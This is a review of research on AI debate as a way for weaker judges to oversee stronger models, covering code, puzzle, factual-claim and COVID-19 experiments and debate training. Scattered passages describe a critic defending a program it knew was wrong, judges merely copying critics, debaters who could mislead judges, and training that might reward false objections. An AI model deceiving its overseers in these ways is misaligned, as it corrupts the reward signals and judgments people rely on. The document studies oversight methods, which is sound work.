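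Jiang and colleagues prove that the judge's ability has little effect on the outcome when the models usually reach agreement. They also assume that the models are trying to find the truth. Their method may work well for getting an answer from two honest experts, but it gives the judge little protection if the experts agree on something false.

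## A critic's help in judging visible code and puzzle answers

Elasky and colleagues studied proposer-critic debates about programming problems and logic puzzles, in which the judge sees the whole problem, the solution and the discussion. As in Jiang and colleagues' work, the two models can agree, but the judge still has to decide whether the answer is right, and the researchers can check each verdict automatically. Kenton and colleagues had found little or no benefit from debate under such conditions. In Elasky and colleagues' study, judges improved a lot with a critic in three of five pairs of models and did not improve in the other two. Where they improved, they ended up about as accurate as the critic, so they may have gained mainly by adopting a stronger model's opinion.

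### Tasks, models and baselines

The programming problems come from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems that uses hidden tests to check whether a program is correct. Elasky and colleagues sampled 1,000 and dropped those that timed out, leaving 976. The puzzles are the 120 in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

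In each pair, the stronger model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer is the judge. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic examines it and takes a stance. They then each make two speeches, writing at the same time in each round, and neither may change sides. The judge can find both right, both wrong, or only one right.

The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer gives two speeches and there is no critic. Elasky and colleagues also ran two shorter versions. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other, it also sees the critic's opening statement. Except in some of the Gemini runs, the judge assessed the same solutions each time, so differences between its verdicts come from what else it read.

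### Why accuracy can mislead

The proposers solved 60% to 74% of the problems, so a judge can score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Let a be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, d the number of wrong ones it rejects, b the number of wrong ones it accepts and c the number of right ones it rejects. Then

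F1 for right solutions = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2d ÷ (2d + b + c)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 140 ÷ 170 = 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A second judge accepts 50 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones. It is also 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.77 and 0.57, so its macro-F1 is 0.67. Only the second judge would be useful for training, because the first would reward every solution equally.

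Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues' LessWrong summary of the study. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more, so debate could look better for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, in which the three successful pairs still gained 7.6 to 10.9 points. For the pair they checked in detail, the bias accounts for only about one point of a 14-point gain in macro-F1.

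### Results for the five pairs

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The number after a Qwen or gpt-oss model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
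| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The estimates for Gemini and Opus are imprecise because they come from only 120 puzzles. Their 95% intervals are about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and about 6 to 26 for Opus, compared with 10.5 to 17.8 for the larger Qwen pair. The last two results are not significant, though the study could have missed gains smaller than three to five points.

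Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but after a debate it correctly judged 92% of the proposed solutions.

### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

Compared with consultancy, debate mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The table shows both kinds of error as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Error | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
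| Gemini 3 Flash | Accepts a wrong solution | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rejects a right solution | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Accepts a wrong solution | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Rejects a right solution | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Accepts a wrong solution | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Rejects a right solution | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

On the puzzles, the proposer's explanations helped the judge recognise right solutions, but also led it to accept more wrong ones. Adding a critic reduced the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted, and the explanations still helped it recognise right ones.

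For Opus 4.5, however, the benefit depends on the baseline. A judge who saw only the solution accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions than a judge who read the debate. Compared with that baseline, debate helped only because the judge accepted correct solutions it would otherwise have rejected.

Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution the more serious error, because it rewards a model in training for bad work, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Only 26% to 40% of the solutions were wrong, so the shares in the table understate how often the judges accepted a wrong one. Even after debate, Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 22% of the wrong solutions, Qwen3.5-35B about 33% and Opus 4.5 about 47%.

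### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must classify solutions better than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The table compares macro-F1 for judges and critics. The critics' scores are calculated from their published error counts. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, such as tracing the program or testing a rule on the example grids.

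| Judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge after debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 90 | 91 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 62 | 74 | 77 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66 | 86 | 83 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 73 | 79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 74 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge nearly always did its own checking. In the other two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Checking fell further, to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B, when the judge had only the critic's opening statement to read.

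All five debaters, including the two whose criticism did not help, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are. This advantage is a familiar reason to expect critics to help, but it does not explain why criticism helped in some pairs and not in others.

The critic's advantage is a convincing explanation, but it suggests the judge is almost unnecessary. In the successful pairs, copying the critic's vote would have scored within about three points of the judge. Elasky and colleagues concede in their LessWrong post that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", although they told it to check everything for itself. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems account for part of this drop, since critics make more mistakes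 on them.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker. A judge could make the same gains by copying a better critic without checking anything. Both unsuccessful pairs failed both conditions, so the results cannot show whether a judge that doesn't check would benefit from a good critic. gpt-oss-20B apparently gave its critic little weight, which was sensible because the critic was worse than the judge. Deferring to the critic would have lowered the judge's score, but the score stayed the same.

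With only five pairs, the type of task or the models' capability could also explain the results. Both puzzle pairs improved but only one of the three code pairs did, and the pairs that improved were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues arrived at their conditions by comparing the pairs after seeing which had improved, and they call the conditions a hypothesis. A stronger test would use the conditions to predict which new pairs will benefit. It should also include critics and judges from different developers, because related models may overlook the same mistakes.

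### A better judge and a simpler prompt

The best evidence about the critic's advantage comes from an experiment that changed it. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in Qwen3.5-122B's finished code debates with another copy of the model. They also tried a simpler prompt for each judge. The original prompt told the judge to trace the program on an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, require a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards accepting it when in doubt.

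| Judge | Prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The gain from debate shrank because the judge's scores without the critic rose, while the scores after debate hardly changed. This would be expected if the judge adopts the critic's opinion, which stayed the same throughout. A judge as capable as the critic gained little from hearing it, so for this pair most of the benefit depended on a capability gap.

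Half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at working alone. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so those gains may be inflated too. For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered scores under every protocol, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. Debate still gave no advantage over consultancy.

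Telling a judge to look for a failing input can lead it to invent one. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly defended a working program. The judge rejected the program, claiming that a line would overwrite the last item in a list whenever an index was −1, even though the line just before it prevented this.

### Three debates in full

Elasky and colleagues publish three complete transcripts, which do not match their summaries of them.

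In the first, the program receives two numbers, n and s. It must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The root's subtree therefore contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejects s as too small only when s is less than n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it builds a tree whose total is 5 instead of reporting that no valid tree exists.

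When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the program, it tried the examples from the problem and one easy case, and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found the mistake and rejected the program.

According to the summary, the critic had pointed out the true minimum, but in the transcript it voted to accept the program. It had tested n = 2 and s = 2, for which no tree exists, and wrongly counted the result as a pass. It noticed the problem while reasoning before its first speech, but kept defending the program because its instructions said "Always represent your position as correct". The judge saw that the critic's test was faulty and built a similar one. The critic helped only by accident, and a judge that copied its vote would have been wrong.

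Similarly, on one of the puzzles, the critic noticed that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but dropped the objection and voted to accept the solution. Opus 4.5 went back to the objection, concluded that no example had two copies, and rejected the grid.

The third transcript is meant to show a judge ignoring a good criticism. The problem is to find how many points on a grid one must block to separate all points within distance n of the centre from those outside. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. This gives the right answers for the problem's examples, where n is 1, 2 and 3, but when n is 4 the program prints 16 instead of 20.

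The critic correctly voted against the program, but its argument attacked a different one, which multiplied n by four. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, noticed this and rightly dismissed the argument. It then tested distances from 0 to 3, as well as 10, but took its expected answer for 10 from the proposer's formula. It accepted the program with 99% confidence. The program handles n = 0 correctly, although the summary says the critic found a real bug there that the judge overlooked.

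None of these debates shows a judge confirming or ignoring a sound objection, so they do little to support the proposed explanation. They also raise doubts about the figures for how often judges checked, which rely on Claude Opus's classifications of the judges' behaviour. The summaries also drew on Claude Opus's reviews, and no person has checked a sample of its classifications. The judges' scores are unaffected, because hidden tests and exact grids determined which verdicts were right.

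### Rebuttals and a second consultant

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. For Qwen3-4B, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not improve its macro-F1.

The critic writes its opening statement before any exchange of speeches, so the gains cannot depend on the debaters answering each other. Earlier studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues also found little benefit from later rounds. Elasky and colleagues suggest a cheaper procedure for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises once and the judge decides. This cost about 2 cents per problem with the larger Qwen pair, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

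Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, which could explain some of its advantage. To test this, Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judges two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own program. Compared with a single consultant, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger pair, which could be chance, and fell by a statistically significant 5.6 points for the smaller pair. The larger pair's score of 71.7 was still well below its score with debate. The smaller pair's results can't be used to test the explanation, because debate had not helped that pair.

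Even for the larger pair, this control is limited because the second consultant defended a different program, so the judge never got another opinion on the first program. A majority vote over several assessments of the same program by the judge would be more informative.

### Mathematics

Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out of the study because bad reasoning can still lead to a right final answer. In a pilot with the larger Qwen models, the critic approved a solution that gave the wrong answer, 300, to a problem about sharing sweets among 25 students. In another debate, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted the most important step without proof. A critic who attacked that step would have made a good point while arguing against a solution that matched the official answer.

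Elasky and colleagues wondered whether the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months. In the first version of their LessWrong post, they report that the models still reached right answers through nonsensical steps. They suggest marking solutions against a list of required steps.

The June update to the post nevertheless adds three pairs tested on more than 700 mathematics problems each, marked by the final answer.

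| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy. But consultancy made all three judges worse than they were with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate raised macro-F1 by about five points for the larger Qwen pair, made almost no difference for gpt-oss and lowered it by five points for the smaller Qwen pair. Consultancy can therefore be a weak baseline even when the consultant defends its own answer. On code and puzzles, by contrast, the three successful pairs gained at least 15 points over the solution alone.

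The choice of measure also matters more here. The larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 was 15.5 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher.

### The February experiments

Three months before the main study, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) reported mostly negative results in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks*. They used smaller models, with GPT-5-nano judging debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judging debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were a partly corrected version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions usually did at least as well as judges who read the speeches.

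The worst failures came when two proposers each wrote a program and defended it against the other. When both GPT-5-mini programs were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge assumed one of two confident opponents had to be right. Most other debate experiments cannot reveal this weakness, because one of their two answers is always correct.

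Elasky and colleagues now blame the coding failures on faults in the benchmark. Their later review found problems in 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 original tasks. One task requires a series of dates that includes both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten dates, but the test accepts only nine. If two models write programs that give ten and the judge accepts both, the benchmark counts two mistakes. Debaters who read the problem carefully may be especially good at convincing a judge that such a program is right.

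This cannot explain the results on the puzzles, where an answer either matches the correct grid or does not. With one proposer and a critic, GPT-5-nano was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Debate did better, 80.1% to 75.0%, only when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the best. The judges may have been too weak, as Elasky and colleagues think Qwen3-4B was in the later study.

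### Whether a single critique is still a debate

Both this protocol and Irving and colleagues' original proposal allow agreement, but in the original each debater wins only if the other loses. Elasky and colleagues tell the models that the review is collaborative and that both win if the solution is right and the critic accepts it. The critic's task is to be accurate rather than to beat the proposer. The reader who questioned macro-F1 called this "a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agree that it isn't adversarial.

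If the judge reads only one critique, nobody can answer the critic, which matters most when the critic is wrong. On the code problems, critics rejected correct programs in 3% to 11% of all debates, often because they traced the program incorrectly. In one case, the critic skipped a line that updated a counter when tracing a working program and concluded that the program would fail. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge who saw only the critique would have had to find the mistake without help.

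The single-critique results are better evidence for model-written criticism than for debate. Earlier studies cited by Elasky and colleagues found that such criticism helps people spot flaws in summaries and code. The single-critique results do not test whether competition makes honesty the winning strategy, because nobody trained these models on the judge's verdicts, and the critic had nothing to gain by misleading the judge. Training could give the critic a reason to mislead, especially if the judge usually follows the critic and so rewards false objections as well as true ones. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* begins to study this by selecting the best of several drafts as a stand-in for training.

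The conditions would also be hard to apply where developers most need help. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic against the judge on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. This is easy for code and puzzles, but for research plans someone would first have to establish which plans were good, and testing the critic on easier plans with known outcomes might not show how it would do on harder ones.

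## People and models judging claims on which they already lean

A factual claim is harder for a judge to test than a criticism of a program, because the judge can trace the code but has to know the fact already or trust someone who does. Carro and colleagues tried debate on such claims in a study accepted at NeurIPS 2026. The debaters had no article or story to read. The judges were 507 people, spread over five experiments, and eight models. People became more accurate after reading debates, but most of the models did not.

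### One hundred claims about little-known technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and exascale supercomputers. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has built a reliable one. One of the specific pairs is about American policy in the 1970s. In the first statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. In the second, it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never flew will tend to choose the second.

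Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each debater had to argue from the general statement that matched its side, which stopped them from converging on the same position in different words. In the published example, one debater cites Concorde's first commercial flights in 1976 and the American ban of 1973. The other replies that you cannot ban something that "doesn't functionally exist."

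This rule may make judging easier. The debater on the wrong side has to defend a broad false claim as well as a narrow one, so a judge who remembers Concorde can reject that debater's case without knowing anything about American policy.

### The first answer as a baseline

Each judge chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence, then read the debate and answered again. The first answer is the direct-answering baseline. Comparing each judge with themselves avoids the risk that a separate group of unaided judges would happen to know more or less than the judges who read debates. It also shows how many right answers a debate overturns, which can't be seen from the difference between two group averages.

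People also said which general statement they believed. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of them to start out believing the false one, so that debate would have as many chances to correct people as to mislead them. The sample was already fairly balanced, and where it was not, a script randomly removed people from the larger group. The researchers told everyone not to consult the internet, chatbots or books.

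No group answered twice with nothing to read in between. Answering again probably makes little difference, since Parrish and colleagues' judges hardly changed when they took a second look without new arguments. The consultancy group also answered twice, and its accuracy did not rise.

### What people gained

In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others, so the comparison can include their answers from before the discussion.

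| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main result, a 16-point gain, is less impressive than it sounds because it took people from below the 50% expected by chance to slightly above it. With 92 people, the final score of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way, which includes 50%.

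The low starting point comes partly from the design. People with the false general belief tended to favor the false specific statement, and Carro and colleagues made sure the study included many such people. But the same procedure produced starting scores of 50% to 52% in the other groups, so chance probably accounts for the rest. In the main experiment, only 20% of the people with the false general belief started with the right specific answer, compared with 30% to 38% in the other groups. When a group starts unusually low by chance, some of its later rise is likely to be regression to the mean.

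Pooling the three debate groups gives a better estimate. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it, a gain of about ten points with a 95% margin of roughly five points either way. Both the gain and the final score are clearly better than chance. The gain is still far smaller than the 28 points in Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, where a program checked the quotations. Used as a training signal, verdicts that are right 58.6% of the time would reward the wrong side about four times in ten.

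Debate helped most when people started with the wrong general belief. In the main experiment, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of those with the correct belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change alone is statistically significant after correction, and the first group had more room to improve. Most people in that group still gave the wrong answer after the debate.

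The comparison with consultancy is less certain than the comparison with people's own first answers. The final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could differ by chance. The changes from before to after differ by about 19 points, roughly two standard errors. Consultancy clearly made people more confident, although they were no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

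Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban, for example, might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People scored 58.4% on the new questions, compared with 50.6% on the ones they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims, and it may, but the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

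### Models that already knew most of the answers

The model judges started from a very different position, as the table shows. The last row gives the pooled human result for comparison.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
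| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| People, three groups pooled | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Of the changes in the models' scores, only GPT-5.2's gain (p = .044) and Gemma's loss are significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss falls just short of significance (p = .068), and it did no better with consultancy, where its score fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 wrong answers and gave up two right ones. However, it judged each debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, so its 198 verdicts cover only about 100 claims. The evidence for a gain is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

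Differences between the prompts also complicate the comparison. For the first answer, the models only had to give a choice and a confidence rating. The prompt after the debate included an instruction to think step by step, which could raise the second score. It also included an instruction not to rely on general knowledge, which could lower the score, because the models had used general knowledge to reach 85% or 90% before the debate. Following that instruction could account for some of Claude Sonnet 4's loss.

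The three small open-weight models favoured whichever side they read first. Without instructions about what to believe, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models therefore sided with the first argument about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in the version of the experiment where Carro and colleagues tested for it.

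In that version, Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like the human sample by telling each judge in advance to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Judges with the true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and judges with the false one from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its assigned errors, going from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because Carro and colleagues told the models both to stay true to the assigned belief and to abandon it for a good enough reason. They acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions.

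### Why people gained and small models lost

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small models may be too weak to follow its arguments. The human results don't fit this explanation well, because Carro and colleagues assume that people are the furthest behind the debaters, yet people gained from debate. They call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

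The results make more sense if knowing facts and weighing arguments are separate abilities. The small models knew more about these topics than people did, with starting scores of 68% to 74%, but they were poor at weighing two opposing cases. People knew very little but could tell somewhat better than chance which case was stronger. A debate can therefore help judges like these people a great deal, but it can make judges like the small models much less accurate.

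This also limits how much the human result supports debate. Qwen had the lowest unaided score of the eight models, but it still scored about ten points higher than people did after reading a debate between two copies of Opus 4.5, so people would have done better to accept Qwen's answers. Carro and colleagues do not report how accurately Opus 4.5 answers the questions on its own, or test open consultancy, so their results do not show whether people did better with debate than they would have by accepting Opus 4.5's opinion.

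### Groups of judges

Combining several people's verdicts helped more than letting them talk. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest score for people in the study. Confidence was also useful by itself, since people who rated theirs at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right about 75% of the time.

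In the discussion groups, people chatted online for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence kept rising.

Voting did not significantly help panels of models. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered the accuracy of their joint verdicts from 49.0% before discussion to 44.0% after. Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% with discussion, but these judges were also assigned different personas, so the variety of models may not have caused the improvement.

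### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people have much stronger opinions. They used 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones, and established the answers from journal articles. From 650 people surveyed, they picked 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them over three rounds. As in Carro and colleagues' study, judges answered both before and after the debate or consultation.

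| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most. These judges did 15.2 points better with debate than with consultancy, while sceptics did 4.7 points better. Compared with the judges' own first answers, however, debate helped both groups by about seven points. The gains over consultancy differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better, so the 15.2 points mostly reflect how badly mainstream judges did with a consultant.

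Consultancy did so poorly because judges often ended up agreeing with the consultant even when it was wrong. They did so in about 63% of those sessions, compared with about 84% of the sessions where it was right. When a judge had started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up about half the time.

The comparison between the two protocols is also weaker because the debate judges were a selected group who had already practised. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average. Their first scores were similar, so they knew no more about the claims at the start, but careful people may learn more from any discussion. The seven-point gain fairly measures what debate did for these judges,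 but less careful judges might have gained less.

The results also show little about correcting biased judges, because sceptics were only two points less accurate than mainstream judges before the debates. Whether someone believes that masks work doesn't determine whether they think cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, so a sceptic can get that question right as easily as anyone else. The general beliefs tested by Carro and colleagues had a much larger effect on the first answers, because each false general statement implied the false specific ones.

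Rahman and colleagues also tested models as judges. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B was right 70.7% of the time, about the same as people. Giving GPT-4o the background and beliefs of one of the human judges raised its score to 78.5% when the debaters knew this profile and 77.3% when they did not. These comparisons do not include the models' scores without debate, so they cannot show that debate helped the models.

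### What the debaters knew and the judges could not check

Rahman and colleagues tested hidden-source debate. For each claim, they collected web pages, including misleading ones that supported the false side, and had GPT-4o expand the search snippets into longer passages. The debaters and consultants could cite this material, but the judges saw only the citations and could not open the sources. As in the debates about stories, an honest debater could therefore give the judge evidence that was otherwise unavailable. But a dishonest debater could also cite a real web page that was wrong, which seldom happens when the only source is a story.

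Carro and colleagues gave nobody a document, so theirs is a shared-question debate, and the gap between debaters and judges is a capability gap. For a lay judge, though, the difference is smaller than it seems. Opus 4.5 remembers that Concorde entered service in 1976. A person who has never heard of Concorde and may not look it up depends on the debater for that fact, as a judge depends on a debater who has read a hidden story. In one respect the judge is worse off, because no program marks the debater's memories as genuine. Carro and colleagues themselves suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which is also how they explain why their model judges gained so little. (The distinction between remembered and documented knowledge matters for working out where debate's benefits come from in general.)

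However, the facts that debaters supply cannot fully explain why people gained from debate. Both debaters state their facts with equal assurance, and one of them is wrong. Consultancy did not help, even though a consultant who is right also supplies facts. Something in the debates must have let people tell the two sides apart. They may have noticed that one side gave dates and names while the other explained them away, or one side's story may have fitted better with something they half remembered.

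The trained judges in the LessWrong study may also have picked up on what the debaters believed. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The models won more often when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand, even though another model rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written in some respects. If the same happens with factual claims, a judge who picks the more convincing side is partly responding to what the debater believes.

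One way to separate these explanations would be to show people the facts each side relied on without the arguments, as Khan and colleagues did with quotations. Another would be to let people use a search engine instead of hearing a debate. For these questions, that is the closest equivalent to letting the judge read the full source, and a few minutes of searching would probably settle most of the hundred claims. Neither team measured how well people do this way.

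## Training debaters when the judge sees the whole problem

Carro and colleagues, like researchers in nearly all earlier experiments, instructed models to debate but did not train them to do so. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. After training, the model would only need to state its answer, without a debate.

Results with untrained debaters are a poor guide to what training would do. Training might teach debaters to find real mistakes and explain them clearly, or to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would end at an equilibrium where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also warned that it might be unstable, because models could learn to be honest, forget how to answer a dishonest opponent, and then start losing to one.

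Training also changes the measure of success from how often the judge is right to how often the model's answers are right. A poor judge can still improve the model if right answers earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, only 43% of the judge's verdicts are correct, but a right answer is six times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

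### One training step

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. The steps below follow the method used in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), but the numbers are invented.

1. The model acts as proposer and writes several solutions. Some give 47, and others give 53 because they count the multiples of 15 twice.
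2. The same model acts as critic and writes a short critique of each solution. It points out the double counting in the second group. In the first group it finds no real mistake, so it complains about a skipped step.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the question, a solution and its critique, and decides whether the answer is right. It votes eight times on each solution.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If the judge accepts 47 in seven votes out of eight and 53 in two, the proposer earns 0.875 and 0.25.
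5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions like the first more likely and solutions like the second less likely.

Elsewhere in the same batch, the algorithm compares several critiques of one solution and reinforces those that win the most votes, while the judge stays unchanged. If a false criticism of 47 wins votes, the algorithm reinforces that too.

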